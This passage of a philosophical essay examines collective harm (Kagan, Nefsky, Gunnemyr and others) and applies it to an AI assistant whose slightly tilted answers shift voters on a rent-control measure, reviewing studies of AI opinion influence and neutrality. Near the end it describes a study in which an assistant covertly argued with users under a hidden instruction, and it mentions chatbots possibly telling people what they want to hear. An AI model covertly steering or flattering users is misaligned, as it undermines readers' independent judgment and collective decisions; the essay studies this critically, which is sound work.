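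If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500, the chance of exactly 18,001 sales is about one in 80 billion, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is about 0.00000006 shirts.

The shirts that Richard expects to burn are a buffer, which absorbs changes in demand before they affect production. Budolfson thinks the trade in animal products resembles Richard's shirt-making more than it first appears to. He also points out that factory farmers could deliberately raise and waste even more animals, until no single purchase had any prospect of affecting their output. The farms would be crueller, yet consequentialist reasoning would give their customers no reason to feel bad about buying from them, which is awkward for consequentialists.

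But a buffer does not remove the trigger. If Richard's sales grew until they centred on 18,000 with the same spread, the chance of hitting the trigger exactly would be about 1 in 1,250, and the expected effect of one purchase would be four shirts. So buffers make some purchases matter much less than the average and others much more. Budolfson has shown that working out the expected effect requires some knowledge of the supply chain. Whether a buffer excuses a particular shopper depends on how far sales are likely to be from the trigger, given her evidence.

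### If the ends differ, some neighbours differ

This arithmetic applies only if some act has a chance of triggering a harm, and in Parfit's case of the harmless torturers it seems that none does. Parfit's answer was that each flip of a switch makes the pain slightly worse, although the victim cannot tell. Kagan finds this hard to believe. He allows that people may suffer unnoticed harms of other kinds, but he thinks pain is bad because of how it feels. If no switch changes how the victim feels, flipping one has an expected effect of zero and a consequentialist cannot condemn it.

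Kagan responds by arguing that such a case is impossible. He imagines a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person, and a victim who answers truthfully when asked whether he is in pain.

1. With no switches on, the victim answers "no".
2. Suppose that no single switch ever makes a difference to how he feels.
3. Then he must give the same answer with one switch on as with none, the same with two as with one, and so on.
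4. So he answers "no" with all thousand switches on.
5. But with all thousand on he is in agony and would answer "yes". So the supposition in step 2 is false, and at least one switch changes how he feels.

The change he attributes to a single switch is smaller than a move from comfort to pain. The first change might be a slight hesitation before the victim says "no". At a later switch, the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. The victim might even miss the change when comparing two neighbouring states directly, and notice it only by comparing each with a third. For instance, the state with 66 switches on might feel the same as no current, while the state with 67 on feels different.

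Kagan's answer to the question in his title is "I might." He concludes that every collective harm of this kind is a threshold case, sometimes with many small triggers and sometimes with a few large ones. He thinks this follows from the concepts alone, so no experiment on pain could refute it.

### Nefsky's reply

The argument closely resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates with wheat. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make a heap out of something that wasn't one already. It follows that two grains are not a heap, nor are three, nor a million. Something has clearly gone wrong, but philosophers have never agreed on what.

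Julia Nefsky used this likeness against Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). To avoid contradiction, Kagan gives up the claim that no switch makes a difference. According to Mattias Gunnemyr's *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), Nefsky replies that we could instead reject another premise or the validity of the reasoning. "In pain" may be vague like "heap", with no sharp point at which it starts to be true. In that case there may be no switch that triggers the pain, and so no chance that mine is the one. Anyone who appeals to expected effects therefore has to show that a single act has some chance of making a difference, not just that many such acts together make a large one.

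The same objection applies to a case that Kagan had thought fairly easy. The people of a fishing village each take one fish too many from a small lake, and the stock collapses. Kagan supposes that there was some number of fish below which the stock could no longer replenish itself, and that somebody's catch took it below that number. But "able to replenish itself" may be as vague as "heap".

The philosopher Richard Chappell answered Nefsky on his blog, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He thinks people misdescribe these cases when they say that no contribution makes a difference. Either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones, and the expected effect is much the same. On this view, "healthy" is a vague word for a lake's fish stock, but each fish that someone takes still leaves slightly fewer to breed.

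This is a good answer about fish, because a smaller stock matters to the village by degrees. It is less convincing about pain. The electric current certainly rises by degrees, but Kagan himself says that a little more current does not matter if it feels the same. Chappell's answer works for the torturers only if the pain also rises by degrees too small to feel. Parfit held that view, and Kagan had hoped to do without it.

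### A boundary that nobody can feel

In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) tested the dispute against three leading theories of vagueness. The example of a man who is 178 centimetres tall shows how they differ. According to the epistemic view, there is an exact height at which people become tall, but we do not know what it is. Three-valued logic allows a statement to be true, false or indefinite, so "this man is tall" may be indefinite. Supervaluationists call a vague statement true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, and false only if it is false on every one. For them, "this man is tall" is neither true nor false, because we could acceptably draw the line at 180 centimetres or somewhere below his height.

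All three theories imply that there is a sharp boundary somewhere between no pain and agony. This is obvious for the epistemic view. In three-valued logic, there must be one switch at which "he is in pain" stops being false and another at which it becomes true. Supervaluationism implies a boundary because every way of making "in pain" precise puts one somewhere, though not always in the same place. Gunnemyr agrees with Nefsky that logic does not require us to accept a boundary, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. We would have to deny that the victim is comfortable at the start, deny that he is in agony at the end, or give up a basic rule of inference.

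So far this favours Kagan. But these theories are mostly about language, and the victim may not be able to feel the boundary they supply. Gunnemyr suggests that with 120 switches on, the victim might feel something and be unsure whether to call it pain. The next switch may make "he is in pain" true. But if he feels no difference, and only felt differences matter, then whoever flipped that switch has triggered nothing that matters.

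Kagan could base his argument on the victim's feelings from the start. If the victim cannot tell any state from its neighbour, then he cannot tell the last state from the first, which is absurd. But this assumes that "cannot tell apart" carries over from each pair to the whole series, which Spiekermann and most other philosophers who have written on the question deny. Comparing both neighbours with a third state would solve the problem only if some third state always revealed the difference, and Gunnemyr sees no guarantee of that. Kagan has not proved that every collective harm has a trigger that matters, although his arithmetic still holds wherever there is one.

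Gunnemyr argues that when an outcome might or might not occur, an act can bring it closer to occurring even if the outcome would have been the same without that act. For example, one person who takes a short cut across a lawn brings the lawn closer to ruin. In his view, this gives her a reason to walk round it, even if her crossing does not trigger the ruin.

### Helping without making a difference

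Nefsky's own proposal also doesn't require a trigger. She had argued that appeals to fairness or group membership fail unless the act itself could play a significant part in producing the outcome. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she explains how an act could play such a part. She thinks it can help to bring an outcome about even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Most philosophers had assumed that an act that makes no difference to an outcome is superfluous.

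James Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?* (2020), explains her account before criticising it. It applies to acts that could be part of what causes an outcome. Such an act could help if, at the time of acting:

1. the outcome may occur;
2. the outcome may fail to occur;
3. if it fails, this may be at least partly because there were too few acts of this kind.

The last condition excludes acts that are causes but serve no purpose. Suppose a driver sees that a parking meter is already paid until six, after which parking is free, but adds a coin anyway. A police officer later sees that the meter shows a time after six and does not give her a ticket. Her coin was part of the cause of her not getting a ticket, but it did not help, because she was never at risk of a ticket for lack of coins. In Parfit's water cart case, by contrast, when each altruist decides whether to pour in her pint,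 the wounded men may still go thirsty because too few people have poured. Her pint could therefore help, which gives her a reason to add it, although no man will notice the extra drop.

Fanciullo objects that the account gives the wrong results once machines replace the other altruists. In one of his cases, you have a pint of water, and a single machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. The chance that the men get enough water is the same as before. Most people would think your pint pointless, since it will be either one of 10,000 pints or the only one, and it won't relieve anyone either way. Yet the case seems to meet all three of the account's conditions.

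A defender of Nefsky could reply that machines do not act, so a lack of acts cannot be why the men go thirsty. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each of which may or may not release one pint. If the machines' releases do not count as acts, you have no reason to add your pint here either, even though each machine is as likely to contribute as the altruist it replaced. He finds this hard to accept, and harder still in a version where everyone else on earth is in the desert and will die without the water.

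In a last variant, the others are people who don't intend to help but may slip on the floor and spill their pints into the cart by accident. Fanciullo counts the spills as unintentional acts, so on Nefsky's account you would have the same reason to add your pint as you had among the altruists. To him that reason seems weaker. He suspects that any reason to contribute depends on whether the others are willing to contribute too, and that Nefsky's account does not explain why their willingness matters.

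The slippery floor is the weakest of these cases, because many philosophers would deny that falling over is an act. The machine cases are harder to answer, but someone who counts expected effects can explain them fairly well if there is a trigger somewhere. With one machine, you know that the cart will hold either almost nothing or almost everything, so you are probably far from any trigger. With 9,999 machines, the total could be close to a trigger. This explanation works whether or not a machine can act, but it relies on the triggers that Nefsky wanted to avoid.

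Frank Hindriks asks how much risk people may impose on one another. In a talk, *Can Harmless Actions Be Impermissible for Reasons of Harm?* (2023), he argued that the purpose of the norm against harm is to protect people by keeping the probability of harm low enough. The norm can therefore forbid an act that turns out to harm nobody, or one that adds to a harm that would have happened anyway. He published *The Problem of Collective Harm: A Threshold Solution* the following year. The threshold in the talk is a limit on the probability of harm, not the point at which harm begins. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks sets similar conditions for duties to contribute to good outcomes. The prospect of helping to bring the outcome about must be good enough, and the person must be able to raise its probability to an appropriate extent.

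Kagan would multiply a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster by the size of the disaster and weigh the result against the benefits of the act. If the disaster is large enough, it may outweigh them. A limit on probability may allow the same risk without this weighing. Supporters of a limit have to say where it lies, and whether it applies to the risk that one act adds or to the total risk from everyone's acts.

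### One answer and one election

In the rent-control case, an answer might slightly lower a reader's support for the measure. It might also leave her vote unchanged, as most answers do, or occasionally flip it. Both descriptions can be true of the same answers, because support changes gradually and a slight drop flips the vote only if the reader was just barely in favour.

Nefsky distinguished similar possibilities in a 2019 survey article. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (Chappell, 2020), she doubts that expected value can solve the problem, because each act has either an extremely small chance of making a difference, as in voting, or a chance of making only a tiny difference.

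If what matters is who wins, we should count flipped votes, and the case resembles buying a chicken at the butcher's counter. The trigger is exact because, by law, the measure passes if more people vote yes than no. Nefsky's point about vagueness therefore doesn't help someone defending the answers. A recount or a lawsuit may make the trigger less exact in a close race, but one vote may still affect whether there is a recount.

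The defender can appeal to Budolfson instead, because a comfortable lead works like a buffer. Suppose forecasters predict the yes vote with a standard deviation of two percentage points, or 60,000 votes out of three million. Suppose also that an answer has a 6 percent chance of flipping its reader's vote, and that the result decides whether tenants or landlords keep $500 million a year. The expected effect of a single answer depends heavily on how close the race is.

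| Expected yes vote | Chance that one flipped vote decides the result | Chance that one answer decides it | Expected transfer per answer, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | $200 |
| 55% | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 57 million | about $9 |
| 60% | 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 670 billion | less than a tenth of a cent |

In an even race, the chance that one answer decides the result is tiny, but the stakes are so large that each answer transfers $200 in expectation. If the transfer is a harm at all, that amount is hard to dismiss as too small to matter. In a safe race, the expected effect is almost zero. The measure lost by 60,000 votes, so no single answer decided it, just as no single customer mattered on the day when 67 people bought chickens. But nobody knew the margin until the count, after the assistant had given its answers.

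The company that sets the answering policy always has a larger chance than this of changing the result. Its tilt lowers the measure's share of the vote by two percentage points, so it changes the result whenever the measure would otherwise have won between 50 and 52 percent. In the even race, the chance of that is about one in three. A limit on probability like the one Hindriks proposes might well rule out adding a chance that large, though it would hardly ever rule out adding one in 2.5 million.

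### A climate of opinion

Many effects of a tilt would never appear in a vote count. Over several years, the answers might help make a state hostile to rent control, so that legislators stop proposing it and tenants' groups stop asking for it. "Hostile" is vague, and no law sets how many sceptical residents make a state hostile, so Nefsky's reply to Kagan is much stronger here than for elections. Even if Gunnemyr is right that our best theories put a sharp boundary somewhere, the answer that crossed it might change only whether the word "hostile" was correct.

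Chappell's reply suits this case if the consequences also come by degrees, for example if legislators offer tenants slightly less with every small fall in support. Each answer then makes a slight difference, and it doesn't matter that the reader fails to notice, because the harm is not a feeling. Kagan can accept this too, since he rejected unnoticed harm only where the harm consists in how something feels. So if each answer slightly lowers a reader's support, the case favours Glover and Parfit's view that tiny differences are real and add up.

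The consequences may also come in jumps. A senator might drop her rent-control bill when a poll shows support below 45 percent, and a newspaper might decide not to run an editorial. Each decision has its own trigger, which supports Kagan's argument, but nobody knows where the triggers are or how large the buffers are. A senator in a safe seat may ignore the polls. Nefsky's demand to show the chance of making a difference is much harder to meet here than in a vote, where forecasters can at least estimate the margin.

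Nefsky's account of helping needs no such estimate. On that account, an answer could help make the state hostile if the state might otherwise stay friendly partly because too few answers leaned that way. But Fanciullo's machines are a problem here too. If only acts count, whether one answer helps could depend on whether an AI's other answers are acts, which seems irrelevant to a tenant. The answers also resemble the single machine more than the 9,999 separate ones, because one policy determines how they all lean. Once the policy is in place, a single answer adds about as much as your pint does after the machine has released its 9,999 pints.

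## Accurate summaries that move readers, and when a shift in opinion is a harm

The rent-control case rests on the assumption that accurate answers with a slight lean can change readers' opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, with 1,912 participants who roughly matched the US population. Each participant read about two events that few Americans know well. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a student coalition, for courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities, which led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

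Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts. The others read summaries by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced. For the default summaries, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative summaries, they first gave it a list of survey questions with liberal or conservative answers, so that it would write from that point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

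| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers to the left about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did, and about as far as the conservative framing moved them to the right.

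GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events, such as anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, in a liberal way, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This suggests that the lean came from the answering policy.

Readability might explain part of the difference, because GPT-4o's sentences were shorter and easier to read than Wikipedia's. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which appears to report on the same experiment, found that readers of the default summaries also remembered more facts, by 0.48 standard deviations. But readers of the conservative summaries remembered at least as much and their opinions moved the other way, so clear writing alone can't explain the direction of the shifts.

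An effect of 0.14 standard deviations is almost exactly what the rent-control example requires among the voters who ask the assistant. Voters' opinions on a real ballot measure would probably be harder to shift. Daniel Karell, the senior author, said in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that the team would probably have found no effect if it had used famous events such as the September 11 attacks, on which people already hold firm views. Many voters have firm views about rent too. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after the reading, not weeks later when people vote. On the other hand, people ask chatbots many questions, and Karell said in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects "could compound" with frequent use, though this experiment did not test that.

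### Why the effect disappears within each group

Shu and colleagues also looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any of these groups. When an effect is small, it can easily be significant in the whole sample but not in any of the groups that make it up.

About 478 people read each kind of text. With that many readers, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.05 between two averages, so a difference of 0.1 is just large enough to count as significant. If the three ideological groups were equal in size, each would have only about 160 readers per text, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.08, so a difference of 0.1 would not be significant. The deliberately liberal summaries had effects of about 0.18 to 0.21 in each group, which would be significant even in groups that small.

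Suppose the default summaries moved every group by 0.1. An experiment of this size would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the effect in any one group, and it would miss the effect in all three groups more than 40 percent of the time.

The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", and found moderate support for "no effect" within each group. But "no effect" can't be correct for all three groups if the overall effect is real, because the overall effect is roughly an average of the group effects. One possible explanation is that "some effect" included much larger effects, so a small one looked more like zero by comparison. Another is that slightly more liberals happened to get the default summaries, which would inflate the overall difference but not the differences within groups. The overall result is not very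 firm, since a true effect anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 would fit the data.

The experiment is even less useful for identifying the people whose opinions moved, because it compares only averages and a reader's own score reveals almost nothing. If scores follow two bell curves 0.14 standard deviations apart, the best possible method of guessing which text a reader saw would be right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If the shift was a harm, those who suffered it are statistical victims, people who must exist given the total but whom no evidence can identify.

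### What a reviewer of one answer can catch

A fair reviewer who saw only GPT-4o's account of the Seattle strike could check the dates and the number of strikers, look for invented events, and object if the account used insulting language or ignored the employers altogether. But every account of a strike has to emphasise something, and she could not tell from one account whether GPT-4o would emphasise the same kind of thing in the next hundred.

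A reviewer needs many answers to detect a lean. Suppose an assistant should mention landlords first half the time but does so 60 percent of the time. The reviewer needs about 200 answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the lean. If the assistant mentions landlords first 52 percent of the time, the same chance of detection requires about 5,000 answers.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) carried out a review on that scale in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collecting 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, the source article fully supported 83 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted fewer than 3 percent. The summaries were also less partisan than the articles, so a reviewer who checked one for slant would usually have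 found it acceptable.

Over the whole collection, though, the browsers toned down partisanship unevenly. When an article was favourable to Republicans, 41 percent of the summaries were more neutral than the article, compared with 23 percent when it was hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35 and 33 percent. All three browsers softened favourable coverage of Republicans more often than hostile coverage.

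The asymmetry may still not be bias. After reading examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express their partisanship in different ways. If praise for Republicans mostly consisted of warm adjectives, for example, while criticism mostly consisted of reported events, then any short summary would lose more of the praise. A large audit can detect an asymmetry that isn't visible in any single summary, but somebody still has to decide what an even-handed set of summaries would look like. The audit measured only the texts, so it doesn't show whether the asymmetry changed any reader's opinion.

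### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

A shift in opinion need not be a harm, since the reader may have learned something. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) looked for a way to tell good influence from bad that people on both sides of an issue could accept.

They took their standard from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions on some proposals, then ask again after the citizens have read balanced briefing materials, discussed the proposals in small groups and questioned competing experts. The change is an estimate of how the wider public would shift if it had the time and help to think the issue through.

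Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half concerned the behaviour of AI chatbots, and others concerned taxes, benefits, energy or voting rules. They had 4,088 people each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. In the policy conversations, the models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, according to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

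The policy conversations tended to raise support more for proposals that had gained more support in a deliberative poll. The relationship was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots. There was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel, so it came from discussing the issue, not just from using a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

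That conclusion depends on a correlation, which can be high even if the chatbot adds a constant push in one direction. Suppose deliberation changed support for four proposals by −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and a chatbot changed it by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot had added two points to every change and turned the first from a fall into a rise. The rent-control example describes a small, constant push of this kind. Detecting it would require comparing the sizes of the changes as well as their pattern.

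The conversations also hardly changed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the original polls. Narrowing that gap is one of deliberation's best-known effects. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, though they did not test this.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people prepared in different ways and then discussed issues such as facial recognition. Discussion brought opinions closer together in every group, most of all among those whom an AI had guided in reflecting on their own views beforehand. Individuals changed their minds by almost the same total amount with and without the AI, so the amount of change is a poor measure of what an AI contributed. The researchers acknowledge that a shift after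 AI-guided reflection could come from careful thought or from steering.

Even if a chatbot shifted opinion exactly as deliberation would, that would not show that people had deliberated. If a court official secretly steers a jury towards the verdict it would have reached anyway, the verdict is right, but the defendant was entitled to jurors who weighed the evidence themselves. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot may produce the same shift as deliberation by different means, and they advise developers not to train models to do well on their test. They also accept that a chatbot might sometimes improve on deliberation, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault.

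For rent control, the obvious experiment would be a deliberative poll on the measure. If well-informed citizens also moved two points against it, it would be hard to say that the assistant had damaged public opinion, although some tenants would still pay more. If they moved two points in favour, the next step would be to find out which considerations the assistant's answers had played down.

### The baseline problem

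We could compare an assistant's answers with standards other than deliberation. Neutral answers would be a simpler standard, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that there are none. A view halfway between left and right is itself a political position. Refusing to answer tends to help whichever side is already stronger. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30 percent, she may take even that plain fact as an endorsement of the current share.

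Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they do not conclude that all answers are equally biased. They also distinguish a single output from the whole system that produces it and from the full range of AI models in use. For example, a refusal may look neutral by itself, but a system that refuses only one side's questions is biased. Conversely, an assistant that puts landlords first in one answer and tenants first in the next can be even-handed overall.

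The experiment on historical summaries had no neutral text either. Karell and colleagues stress that they do not regard Wikipedia as unbiased and chose it because people consult it. So we can infer from the difference of 0.1 that the two texts differ in their effect on readers, but not which of them leans. Averaging the scores for the deliberately liberal and conservative summaries gives a midpoint of about 3.52. Wikipedia's readers were about 0.05 below that, and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries were about 0.05 above it. By this measure, Wikipedia leaned about as far to the right as GPT-4o leaned to the left. The measure is weak because the two framings may not have been equally strong, but the data contain no better one.

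Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose letting people on both sides of an issue judge whether an answer is neutral. They call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it equally and neither side's approval could be higher without lowering the other's. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT 5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 from the more liberal side and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Liberals also rated the ordinary answers of Claude, Gemini and Llama higher than conservatives did, while Grok's average was about even. The gap varied by issue, and on school vouchers conservatives gave most of the models higher ratings than liberals did.

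When the researchers told GPT 5.4 to give each side one short paragraph, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68. A developer can therefore reduce a tilt fairly easily, at least as readers judge it. But approval is an imperfect guide to influence, because readers may approve of an answer that shifts their opinion without their noticing. And if both sides share a false belief, an answer that repeats it will please both.

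The persuasion researcher Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would have done without it. Comparing AI answers with perfectly neutral ones would therefore not show how AI has changed public opinion, because few voters would have read a neutral answer otherwise. Similarly, a new drug can look effective compared with a placebo but useless compared with the existing treatment. In experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs afterward than people who looked nothing up, but not more accurate than people who searched the web. Comparisons with texts by scientific experts gave mixed results, and ChatGPT sometimes did worse.

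Web search is tilted too. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) cites experiments in which rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the voting intentions of up to 20 percent of undecided voters. The rent-control measure got 49 percent with the assistant's tilted answers and would have got 51 with even ones. Suppose it would have got 48 if voters had used a search engine instead. Then the assistant raised support by one point compared with search, but its tilt lowered support by two points compared with even answers. The tenants would have lost with search too, so having the assistant did not make them worse off, but its tilt did, because they would have won with even answers.

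Comparing opinion before and after can mislead, because opinion moves during a campaign for many reasons. A voter who drops from 52 to 48 while using the assistant might otherwise have dropped to 40 after reading her neighbour's leaflets. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), a law review article, discusses this kind of before-and-after "historical worsening" alongside the counterfactual view of harm.

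Tappin thinks we should measure the effect of chatbots on society against whatever people would otherwise have done. That is sensible, but a complaint against the company depends on what else the company could easily have done, and it could easily have varied the order. Similarly, a doctor who carelessly gives a patient the worse of two equally available drugs can't excuse herself by saying that without her the patient would have had no drug at all. The choice of comparison also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means.

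### Exhaust fumes and minor insults

If the tilt does shift opinion by some fair measure, the damage might be what the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called an accumulative harm. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, explains this as a harm to a person that many people's actions cause together, although no single action would be enough. Kernohan's example, like one of Parfit's, is car exhaust. The definition leaves open whether each act contributes a little, so both sides in the dispute over the harmless torturers could accept it.

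Kernohan argues that rights work well against a single polluter but cannot justify protecting people from pollution that accumulates from many sources. The assistant does not fit neatly into either category. It gives a million answers, but they all come from one answering policy, so it resembles a single polluter with many chimneys. Someone who objects to the resulting shift in opinion would not need to find fault with each answer, but would still have to show that the shift is harmful.

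In a later book, Kernohan applied the idea to culture. He argues that an oppressive culture spreads false assumptions about who is entitled to what, and he compares this "cultural pollution" to ordinary pollution because it is diffuse and people do not notice it. Suppose a girl's relatives joke about clever women, her teachers give the difficult questions to boys and her neighbours ask only her brother about his plans. She could shrug off any one of these minor expressions of contempt, but together they may convince her that she matters less than her brother. According to Kernohan, this damages her fundamental interests in self-respect and in knowing what is good. She may never complain, because someone who has absorbed such a belief does not see it as an injury.

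This account explains how a change in belief can itself be a harm, even before anyone acts on it. It doesn't cover someone who merely comes to oppose rent control, because that doesn't make her think less of herself. The account would fit better if the assistant's answers about tenants mentioned unpaid rent and damaged flats slightly too often. Readers might gradually come to see tenants as less deserving, and some tenants might start to see themselves that way. This would harm those tenants regardless of the election result.

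The comparison with pollution is weakest where people disagree about values. Doctors can measure damage to a lung without settling any political question, but we can call a belief pollution only if we are confident that it is false or degrading. Kernohan has good reason to be confident, because he starts from the moral equality of persons, which liberals already accept. Supporters and opponents of rent control share no such starting point about housing policy.

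### The free-speech objection

Kernohan concludes that a liberal state must play a strong role in reforming the cultural environment. This would alarm many liberals, because such a state would have to judge which opinions do damage.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made this worry precise in what he called the Millian Principle. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it excludes two kinds of harm from any justification for legal restrictions on speech: the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of what someone said, and the harm that follows when speech persuades people that an act is worth doing and they do it. The principle would block both of the obvious arguments for regulating the assistant's answers, which are that they gave voters false beliefs about landlords and that they cost tenants money by persuading voters that voting no was worthwhile.

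The principle is about what the law may restrict. It does not imply that the answers did no harm or that the company acted well. A newspaper, for example, can treat a candidate unfairly without breaking any law. The principle also assumes that listeners weigh reasons for themselves. That assumption fits a campaign leaflet, which openly takes a side, better than a tilt that shows up only across thousands of answers.

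Mill's harm principle allows the state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, points out that if every negative effect on a person counts as harm, the principle hardly protects liberty. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, call the task of limiting what counts a "scope problem". The problem is serious when the effect is a shift in opinion. If an answer harms tenants whenever it makes rent control less popular, then an honest economist also harms tenants by publishing a study that has this effect, and harms landlords by publishing one that makes rent control more popular.

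Governments may also misuse the power to correct a tilt. Stray and colleagues mention that in July 2025 the White House required AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". If Fisher and colleagues are right that no answer is completely neutral, officials who enforce such a rule can always find something to object to, and they are likely to look hardest at answers they dislike.

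### False beliefs, lost independence and shared errors

To object convincingly to the assistant, a critic therefore has to show more than that opinion moved and somebody lost. Readers might have ended up with false beliefs, lost some of their independent judgment, or all made the same error because they relied on one source.

False belief is the easiest harm to test for, because some questions have correct answers. True statements can still mislead. If every answer accurately describes a landlord who stopped renting and few mention those who carried on, readers may overestimate how many stopped. A researcher could ask readers to estimate that number and compare their estimates with the records. The experiment on historical summaries does not show this kind of harm. Readers of GPT-4o's summaries knew more facts than readers of Wikipedia, and the opinions that shifted were on questions with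 no agreed correct answer, such as when strikes are appropriate.

A reader can lose independent judgment without coming to believe anything false. If she knows that a leaflet comes from the landlords' association, she can allow for its slant, but she can't do that when she doesn't know the slant is there. The loss is clearest when a developer secretly instructs a chatbot to argue for one side, but it also occurs when the slant is accidental, because the reader is still unaware of it.

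People do make such allowances when they can. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk 2,144 people out of common misconceptions. Of those who received no warning, 34 percent reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who first read a strong warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning made people more cautious but left more of them with a misconception. Protecting readers' independence can therefore make their beliefs less accurate, and someone who wants to protect readers has to decide how much accuracy to give up. A narrower warning about which way the answers lean on a particular issue, and by how much, might reduce accuracy less.

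An error that all readers share can do harm even when the answers bring most of them closer to the truth. Suppose that 20 of every 100 landlords would stop renting under the new law. Before asking the assistant, voters' guesses are typically off by about 8, but are as likely to be too high as too low. Across a million voters these errors almost cancel, and the average guess is off by about 0.01. If everyone then asks the assistant and comes away believing the number is 23, most voters are closer to the truth than before, but the average guess is off by 3.

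The effect on a vote can be drastic. Suppose each voter supports the measure as long as she thinks fewer than 22 landlords in 100 would stop renting. If everyone knew the truth, everyone would vote yes. About 60 percent would vote yes based on their original guesses, but nobody would after asking the assistant. Real voters do not all share one cut-off, so a real shift would be much smaller, but the mechanism is the same. Unlike the torturers' victims, most of these voters gain something because they end up better informed, and the harm is in the decision they make together.

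Competition between assistants would help only if their errors differed. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a range of models with different leanings could make the collection more neutral than any single model. The evidence that such a range exists is mixed. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between six models in how they moved people on any of 12 topics, apart from one difference that did not survive a correction for multiple tests. But only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect small differences. All three browsers in the news audit had the same asymmetry about Republicans, but Grok's ordinary answers leaned differently from those of the other models that Stray and colleagues tested.

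Using several assistants may not protect a voter either, even if she compares them carefully. Her neighbours may rely on just one, and if AI also edits their online posts, its slant can reach her through people she trusts.

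## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

The experiment on historical summaries could not test Karell's suggestion that the effects compound with frequent use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks, and had it covertly argue with some of them about universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person. They picked UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. Both facts should make covert persuasion easier.

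Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the assistant. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the view of UBI they had expressed beforehand, or to argue a random side if they had been neutral.
- For 1,106 people, the assistant had no such instruction.
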